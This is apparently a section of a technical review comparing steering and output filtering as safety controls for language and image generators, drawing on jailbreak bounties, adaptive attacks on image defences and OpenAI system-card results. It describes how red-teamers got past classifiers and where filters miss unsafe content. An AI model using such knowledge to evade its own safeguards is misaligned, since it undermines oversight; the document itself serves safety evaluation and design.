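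These three theorems don't rule out checking the output. If the model solves the puzzle and writes out instructions for a bomb, an output filter can read them. The theorem about output filters needs another assumption, that harm itself is hard to recognise. For every model, there is then a second model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that use more computing time than the model, because a puzzle takes far less time to write than to solve.

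Such an output might be a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain groups of clients. The theorem does not apply to a nude picture or to a recipe that any chemist would recognise as one for poison, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to identify.

The theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that any deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their main construction may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than 60 million dollars from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Their result is a good reason to distrust anyone who guarantees that a small prompt filter will protect every model, but it doesn't show how often attacks on a particular filter will succeed.

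Ball and colleagues also conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. This doesn't settle the choice in favour of steering, because they don't prove that such access is enough. Gupta and colleagues' result on conditional sampling shows that exact steering can also be intractable in the worst case. Choosing between steering and filtering therefore requires testing both.

### Anthropic's classifiers for language models

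The largest published tests of this kind are of filters. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used one classifier to read the request and another to read the response as the model wrote it. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it, so they could cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

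Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary of the work, reports that 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in similar detail to an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for use in a real service.

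Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks instead of people. It refused more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak probably came from the public round that followed the prototype test.

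*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, which judge each response together with the request that led to it. Further testing had shown that attackers could exploit the original classifiers because each saw only one side of the exchange. But two such attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA's hardest science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

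The production system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a linear formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway while writing. It costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimate for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from a small Claude model reads the exchange as well. The final score is

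0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where each z is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. This is still a filter, because it can stop a response but doesn't influence the choice of tokens. However, it uses the internal information that is supposed to be steering's advantage. An attacker must also deceive two detectors that tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

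Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but many harmful responses begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training loss at each token t in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. Nearly all the weight falls on the tokens with the highest averaged scores, so a low score on an innocent opening adds little to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single high-scoring false alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a response.

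The next table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute is relative to the 2025 design.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
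| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (production) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the production system would add less than 1%. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. It includes correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of traffic was refused wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their table the older design refused only 0.073%. Two of the newer designs also refused less than the production system.

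The evidence that the production system is harder to break is weaker. Its attackers spent about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which they found after 30 hours of work. If the system were as easy to break per attempt as the 2025 design, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but attackers usually refine one idea over many attempts. The four designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

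Expertise can matter more than the number of attempts. Participants in the bounty on the third design in the table found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production system's clean result therefore shows that it withstood the participants in its bounty, but better-equipped attackers might succeed.

### Three image defences and a safety checker

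Three recent defences for image generators intervene at different points before the picture is finished. SafeGuider acts before sampling starts. The generator's text encoder turns a prompt into a list of vectors, and the vector for the end-of-text marker summarises the whole prompt. A small network classifies this vector as safe or unsafe. If the vector is classified as unsafe, a search removes words from the prompt until the network classifies the new vector as safe, while keeping the prompt as close as possible to its original meaning. The sampler then runs normally.

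Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside the standard safety checker and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). The ranges below cover four collections of sexual prompts and two of other harmful prompts, none of which were used to train SafeGuider.

| Control | Sexual prompts: attack success | Sexual prompts: nudity removed | Other prompts: attack success | Other prompts: harm removed |
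|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker, on the finished picture | 7.4% to 40.3% | 73% to 81% | 20.9% to 93.6% | 0% to 16% |
| SLD at maximum strength, during sampling | 49.2% to 91.3% | 41% to 68% | 3.0% to 16.1% | 90% to 94% |
| SafeGuider, before sampling | 0.01% to 5.5% | 82% to 89% | 0.01% to 1.4% | 93% to 95% |

The attack success columns make SafeGuider look far better than it is, because they measure different things. An attack on SLD counts as successful if a detector finds unsafe content in the pictures, while an attack on either of the two methods that use a filter counts if the input gets past the filter. SafeGuider's figure therefore leaves out prompts that it flagged and rewrote but that still produced nudity.

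The removal columns use the same detectors for every method, so they give a fairer comparison. On sexual prompts, SafeGuider beats the ordinary checker by only 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the collection. On other harmful prompts, SLD does almost as well as SafeGuider, while the checker removes almost nothing because it looks only for sexual content. Neither steering nor checking the output wins overall, and the kinds of content the classifier covers matter more than the stage at which it acts.

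Of the three studies, only the one by Qi and colleagues tested attackers who adapted to the defence. The team attacked its own system, SafeGuider, with full knowledge of how it works. On one collection of prompts, attacks succeeded 87.2% of the time against the unprotected generator, 0.46% against SafeGuider when they weren't adapted to it, and at most 1.84% when they were. Prompts that were better at getting past the recogniser were less likely to produce nudity, which kept the success rate low. These results are encouraging, but they come from one team testing its own defence, and an attacker who can try many prompts would have a higher than 1.84% chance of succeeding at least once.

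GuardPaint acts during sampling, but so late that it resembles an output filter that also repairs what it flags. Near the end of the run, a network examines a decoded version of the noisy state and marks any nudity or violence. A second model then paints five alternatives for the marked region, and the system keeps the best one if it is safer and still fits the prompt. Otherwise, the run continues unchanged.

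On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint cut the success rates of two kinds of attack from 8.25% to 1.94% and from 7.00% to 1.79%. It helped less on FLUX.1, where the rate for one kind fell from 8.25% to 6.99%. Dhoot and colleagues took the figures for unprotected models from an existing benchmark, so differences in set-up could explain part of the change. These starting rates are far below the 64.6% and 96.4% that Qi and colleagues measured on an unprotected FLUX.1 with other prompts, so the final rates of the two defences aren't comparable.

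The attackers could only query the generator and did not adapt to GuardPaint. Dhoot and colleagues say that an attacker who knew the network that detects unsafe content might be able to avoid triggering a repair. That network misses 22% of nude images in an ordinary test. Each step that GuardPaint checks and repairs adds 7 to 8 seconds on the older generators and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1.

The third defence, from October 2026, is early interception. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt, so Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, subtract one set of activations from the other at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, summarise the differences and pass them to a simple linear classifier. If the classifier's score is too high, the run stops after step 15. This is a filter on a partial output, since it never changes a picture it allows.

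When the threshold was set to stop 5% of harmless prompts, the method caught an average of 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. The best of six other detectors caught 77.6% to 90.8%. Li and colleagues trained the classifier without any attack examples, so it did not just learn to recognise known attacks. It still missed 22% of one attack collection on one generator. The collections were fixed in advance, and no attacker adapted to the method.

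Each interception saves 61% to 72% of the time a full run takes, but on a public service where unsafe requests are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that most of the stopped runs were harmless. The study did not include a checker on the finished picture among its six alternatives, so it can't show how much detection a service would lose by stopping runs early.

### What a fair test would require

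To compare steering with filtering, a tester should test each on the same generator and give attackers the same forbidden tasks. Both controls should also be set to do equal damage to harmless requests, since either can look secure if it is strict enough. Li and colleagues match their detectors this way, with each affecting 5% of harmless prompts. Steering refuses nothing, so the tester should count as damage any harmless output that loses something the user asked for.

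The attackers should know exactly how each control works and develop separate attacks on each. Reusing a fixed collection of prompts can bias the result. For example, if the prompts were collected because they once got past a filter, steering will look better by comparison. The tester should assign attackers to the two controls at random, with the same hours, attempts, computing power and pay. Each attempt should count as one request, however many times the service regenerates the output before it replies.

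People, or a judge that neither safeguard uses, should then score what the attacker received and record how useful it was, because an attack that gets past a safeguard but ruins the model's answers has achieved little. Testers should report how success grows with the number of attempts and how long the first success took. Confirming a very low success rate requires a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than once in 200,000 attempts, roughly the rate found for Anthropic's production system, a tester would need about 600,000 independent attempts without a success.

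The test should cover the complete service as well as the classifier. In the 2025 prototype test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a response. One resulting report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

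## Combining both in a deployed service

A service with both an output filter and steering can filter first and steer only the requests that fail. OpenAI did this in 2023 with DALL-E 3, a diffusion model that generated images for ChatGPT users. OpenAI's later image systems put more checks around the generator, and their published test results show how much the layers duplicate each other's work.

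### DALL-E 3's guided second attempt

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several safeguards that acted before the model generated an image. ChatGPT could refuse a request, and a text classifier and lists of forbidden terms screened it. ChatGPT then rewrote the requests that passed, for instance by removing the names of public figures. Image classifiers checked the finished picture.

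The text checks were not enough on their own. Testers could get images of blood by asking for "red liquid". Even an innocent request for a leisurely picnic in the park occasionally produced a sexually suggestive picture. In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images showed public figures, and the model sometimes drew them when the request didn't name them.

OpenAI built its own classifier for nudity and sexual content, which the card calls "racy". It feeds the picture through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and a small second network turns CLIP's output into a score. The developers first labelled each training picture by whether a text classifier had judged its prompt unsafe, but unsafe prompts can produce safe pictures, so many labels were wrong. They then relabelled the pictures with a commercial image classifier from Microsoft, choosing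 the threshold after checking 1,024 pictures by hand.

The classifier also missed pictures where only a small area was offensive. To correct this, the developers took harmless pictures and pasted a racy image over a fifth of each one. A classifier trained on these alone might have learned to detect pasted patches, so they also made copies with a harmless image pasted in the same place.

| Version of the classifier | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Racy pictures caught, early trial | Racy pictures caught, 64 hard cases |
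|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Relabelled pictures | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More relabelled pictures | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Pasted patches | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Highest score from three crops | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The last version scores three crops of each picture, because a single central crop cuts off the ends of wide or tall pictures. Taking the highest of the three scores can add false alarms but not remove any, yet the rate stayed at exactly 10.4%. The pictures used to measure it were probably all square, in which case the rate for other shapes is unknown.

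When DALL-E 3's classifier flagged a picture as racy, the service resubmitted the prompt and used classifier guidance to steer sampling away from whatever the classifier detects. Because a flag led to a second attempt rather than a refusal, the service could tolerate wrongly flagging one harmless picture in ten. The card doesn't specify whether the developers trained the classifier on noisy states or applied it to the clean-sample estimate.

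Steering only after the classifier flags a picture takes less computation than guiding every run. If it flags 10 pictures in 100, the service draws 110 pictures, and only the last ten need the extra computation for guidance. The other 90 users get exactly what the base model drew. Guiding every run would also alter many pictures that had nothing wrong with them.

On prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy or borderline pictures, the rate of such pictures "dropped to 0.7%" in the launch version. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to guidance, because OpenAI gives no starting rate and the launch version had other improvements. OpenAI doesn't report what a second attempt without guidance would have achieved, though new noise alone should prevent many unintended results. Its evaluations also relied on output classifiers to judge the pictures. If the classifier used for steering also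 judged these pictures, the 0.7% leaves out any racy or borderline ones it failed to recognise.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a base model produces 100 unsafe pictures in response to 1,000 requests, and a filter misses 10 of them. Engineers then add steering that prevents 80 of the 100. If the filter still misses 10% of the remaining 20, 2 unsafe pictures get through. But steering may mostly have prevented pictures that the filter would have caught anyway. If the remaining 20 include 8 of the 10 that the filter misses, its miss rate rises to 40% and 8 unsafe pictures get through.

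| Arrangement | Unsafe pictures drawn | Blocked | Shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Steering and filter, unrelated errors | 2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Steering and filter, overlapping errors | 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

So the same steering can reduce the number of unsafe pictures that users see by 80% or by only 20%. In both cases it prevents most of the filter's blocks, which helps users who wanted an acceptable picture even when safety barely improves.

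A test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which was released in April 2026, gave a result close to the last row. The system has a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which a reasoning model develops the request before the picture appears. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. This changes the request rather than steering the model mid-sampling, but it creates the same problem for the filter because it changes which unsafe pictures are left to catch.

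The testers used 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures and ran them more than twice in thinking mode to collect enough failures. A grading model judged every picture ten times. For each picture it found unsafe, the testers recorded separately whether the check on the request and the check on the picture would have stopped it.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
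| Unsafe before any blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe pictures missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe and not blocked, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

(The card's text at one point calls the 22% and 6.7% "blocking at the generation layer". Its table defines them as the shares of pictures that the grader found unsafe.)

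Thinking mode made unsafe pictures 3.3 times rarer, but the safeguards' miss rate on them was 3.2 times as high, so the share of all pictures that were unsafe and unblocked barely changed. If the miss rate had stayed at 3.9%, that share would have been only 0.26% in thinking mode. The request check lost the most effectiveness, presumably because the reasoning model had already dealt with the requests that looked harmful. The exact miss rate in thinking mode is uncertain because the reruns could count the same difficult prompt several times, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

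Within each mode, the errors of the two checks were almost unrelated. In standard mode, the request check caught 60 of the 87 unsafe pictures that the picture check missed, or 69%, compared with 77% of all unsafe pictures. In thinking mode, the request check caught 49 of the 107 that the picture check missed, or 46%, compared with 48% overall. Both checks overlapped instead with the reasoning model, which removed the cases that were easiest for all three.

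### What the later image systems disclose

Guidance like DALL-E 3's depends on the type of generator. In an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI (2025) explained that the model's new image generator was autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece from what it has already produced. A check on finished images still works with such a model, but a method for steering a diffusion sampler has to be redesigned. The system cards for Images 2.0 and its successor, Images 2.5, describe checks on the request, any uploaded image and the final image, but neither lists steering of the image sampler.

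OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and retests Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. The last three rows below are for Sunburst.

| Model or category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, all prompts | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Flare, all prompts | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sunburst, all prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
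| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Both new models gave safe pictures more often than Images 2.0 and triggered fewer blocks, and these differences are statistically significant. The differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown are not significant, so the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% may be due to chance. Results from different cards aren't directly comparable. Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% in the April test and 1.64% in the September one, a change that reflects differences between the tests more than the product itself.

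The "blocked" column combines requests stopped before generation with pictures stopped afterwards. A blocked request might have led to a safe picture, so the column can't show how many blocks were necessary. The service does track the stage at which a block happens. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about excessive blocking, quotes an error message that gives the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual".

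Even so, one can put a lower limit on the miss rate for each category. The percentages for wrongdoing fit 7 unsafe pictures shown and 25 blocks among 245 prompts. If every block was necessary, the safeguards missed 7 of 32 unsafe cases, or 22%, and the true rate is higher if some blocks were unnecessary. For sexual content, the figures fit 1 unsafe picture shown and 172 blocks, which gives a minimum of 0.6%. The counts are small, but the miss rate clearly differs a lot between categories, which can't be seen from an overall figure of 1.09%. A picture that would help with a fraud may be much harder to recognize than one that shows a naked person.

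The current version, Images 2.6, has its own card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, and the rates for 2.5 shouldn't be assumed to apply to it. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reports use of 4 billion images a week. At that volume, wrongly blocking one harmless picture in a thousand would stop about 4 million a week. The cards for 2.0 and 2.5 don't report this error because they test only prompts meant to cause trouble. Anthropic's account of its text classifiers is more informative because it gives the share of real traffic that each design refused. Runway, another maker of image and video tools, describes safeguards at an earlier stage in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, including classifiers and matching against known files to keep sexual material out of the training data.

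### Why steering and filtering need different classifiers

DALL-E 3 used one classifier both to flag a picture and to steer the generation of its replacement. This is convenient, but guidance can exploit the classifier's mistakes and leave the new picture unsafe in a way the classifier doesn't detect.

The filter described earlier catches 90 of 100 unsafe pictures. If the service blocks those 90, users see the other 10. If it instead redraws the 90 with guidance from the same classifier and checks the results with that classifier again, all 90 replacements might pass even though 9 are still unsafe. Users would then see 19 unsafe pictures, nearly twice as many as with plain blocking, while the logs show no remaining flags. An independent filter that caught 90% of unsafe pictures would let about 2 of the 19 through.

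The human labels in *Decoupled Safety Control* suggest that this happens in practice. When a steering method's developers had apparently used NudeNet to choose its stored unsafe examples, NudeNet flagged far fewer of the method's pictures than people did.

The filter should use a different image encoder from the first classifier, and preferably different training pictures and a different source of labels. A different random start alone isn't enough to make it independent. The DALL-E 3 classifier's only input is what CLIP extracts from a picture. If CLIP gives nearly the same numbers to a harmless picture and an unsafe one, no small network on top can separate them, and a second classifier built on CLIP would fail on the same pair.

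Guidance and final checks favour different classifier designs. A classifier used for guidance has to run at many sampling steps, provide a gradient and work on partly denoised pictures. A final check runs once and needs no gradient, so it can be a much larger model that reads the request along with the picture. The checks in Images 2.0 suggest how useful different inputs can be. One checked requests and the other checked pictures. Both missed some of the same cases, but the request check caught nearly as large a share of the unsafe pictures that the picture check missed as it did of all unsafe pictures.

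Engineers can also undo this separation by accident if they raise the guidance strength until the filter stops flagging pictures. They are then selecting for outputs that pass the filter, even though its gradient never enters the sampler. When choosing the strength, they should have the pictures judged by people or by a third classifier used for nothing else.

### Setting up the layers

The first step is to measure the base model's violation rate with no safeguards, using human labels on the service's own requests, and to record the category of each violation. Adversarial prompts belong in a separate set, because a combined rate would depend mostly on how many of them the testers included.

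The filter comes next. It should first run in the background on what staff and test accounts generate, recording verdicts without blocking anything. The April test of Images 2.0 is a good model. The testers generated a picture even when the request check would have refused, so they could count what each check caught alone and what it added to the other. They should also have counted wrongful blocks this way, by having the grader look at the acceptable pictures that either check would have stopped. Wrongful blocks add up across layers, so two checks that each stop 2% of acceptable outputs can together stop nearly 4%.

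A service can set different moderation thresholds for different categories of content, depending on how much harm a single missed output would do. OpenAI applied especially strict thresholds to content involving minors in its video generator Sora 2. A service might accept many wrongful blocks in that category but very few for cartoon violence.

A service should add steering only after the filter has run long enough to show where blocks are frequent. A high block rate alone doesn't justify steering. In the September test, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, but the testers had written those prompts to get forbidden pictures, so refusing them was right. Steering is for requests like the picnic, where the user wanted an acceptable picture and the generator produced an unacceptable one.

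Even there, the service should compare guidance with an ordinary redraw by randomly assigning flagged requests to one or the other and having people judge the results. A redraw is enough for requests that fail only now and then, so guidance matters mainly for those that fail almost every time. Waiting time limits both. The faster Images 2.6 model takes at least six seconds to make a low-quality picture, so a second attempt would bring the wait to at least twelve. To avoid such a delay, OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 without a second language model that rewrote prompts, though it had raised DALL-E 3's score for portraying people in varied ways from 64.0 to 77.1.

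Once steering is running, the old filter threshold is out of date. In the example with overlapping errors, suppose the filter also blocks 2% of safe pictures. Before steering, it made 108 blocks per 1,000 requests, 90 of them (83%) correct. After steering, it makes about 32, 12 of them (38%) correct. The filter hasn't changed, but steering has removed most of the unsafe pictures it used to block. Lowering the threshold might let it catch 16 of the 20 remaining unsafe pictures while blocking 4% of the safe ones. This would halve the unsafe pictures shown, from 8 to 4, and add about 20 wrongful blocks. The service has to decide whether that is a good exchange, and it can't rely on the original calibration, which used unsteered pictures.

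Retraining the filter on its misses may be better than moving the threshold. The misses are among the delivered pictures, so people have to label a sample of those as well as the blocked ones. In this example about 0.8% of delivered pictures are unsafe, and finding 50 of them by random sampling would take about 6,000 labels. Labelling mostly pictures that scored just below the threshold takes fewer labels, but some of the sample must still be random because the filter can give very low scores to unsafe pictures it fails to recognise. The engineers should repeat the calibration whenever they change the generator, the steering classifier or the guidance strength. If only some modes use steering, they need a separate calibration for each mode.

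The block rate is the easiest figure to monitor after launch, but it is also easy to misread. It can fall because steering works, because steering has started to produce unsafe pictures that the filter misses, or because users' requests have changed. Regular human labelling of delivered pictures separates the first two explanations. If reviewers find nothing unsafe in 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, the true rate of unsafe pictures is probably below 0.1%. To detect a change in requests, the service can turn steering off for a small random share of them, keep the filter on, and track how often the filter blocks the resulting pictures.

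The log for each request should record whether steering acted, which check blocked the output, and the category and score, so that engineers can trace a sudden rise in complaints to one layer and switch it off while keeping the other. Engineers should also evaluate classifiers in live use, because precision on real traffic can differ from precision on stored test pictures. OpenAI (2026) treats the two separately in the model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so the service also needs a slower review of whole conversations. In Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers to look for biological misuse, and sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern.
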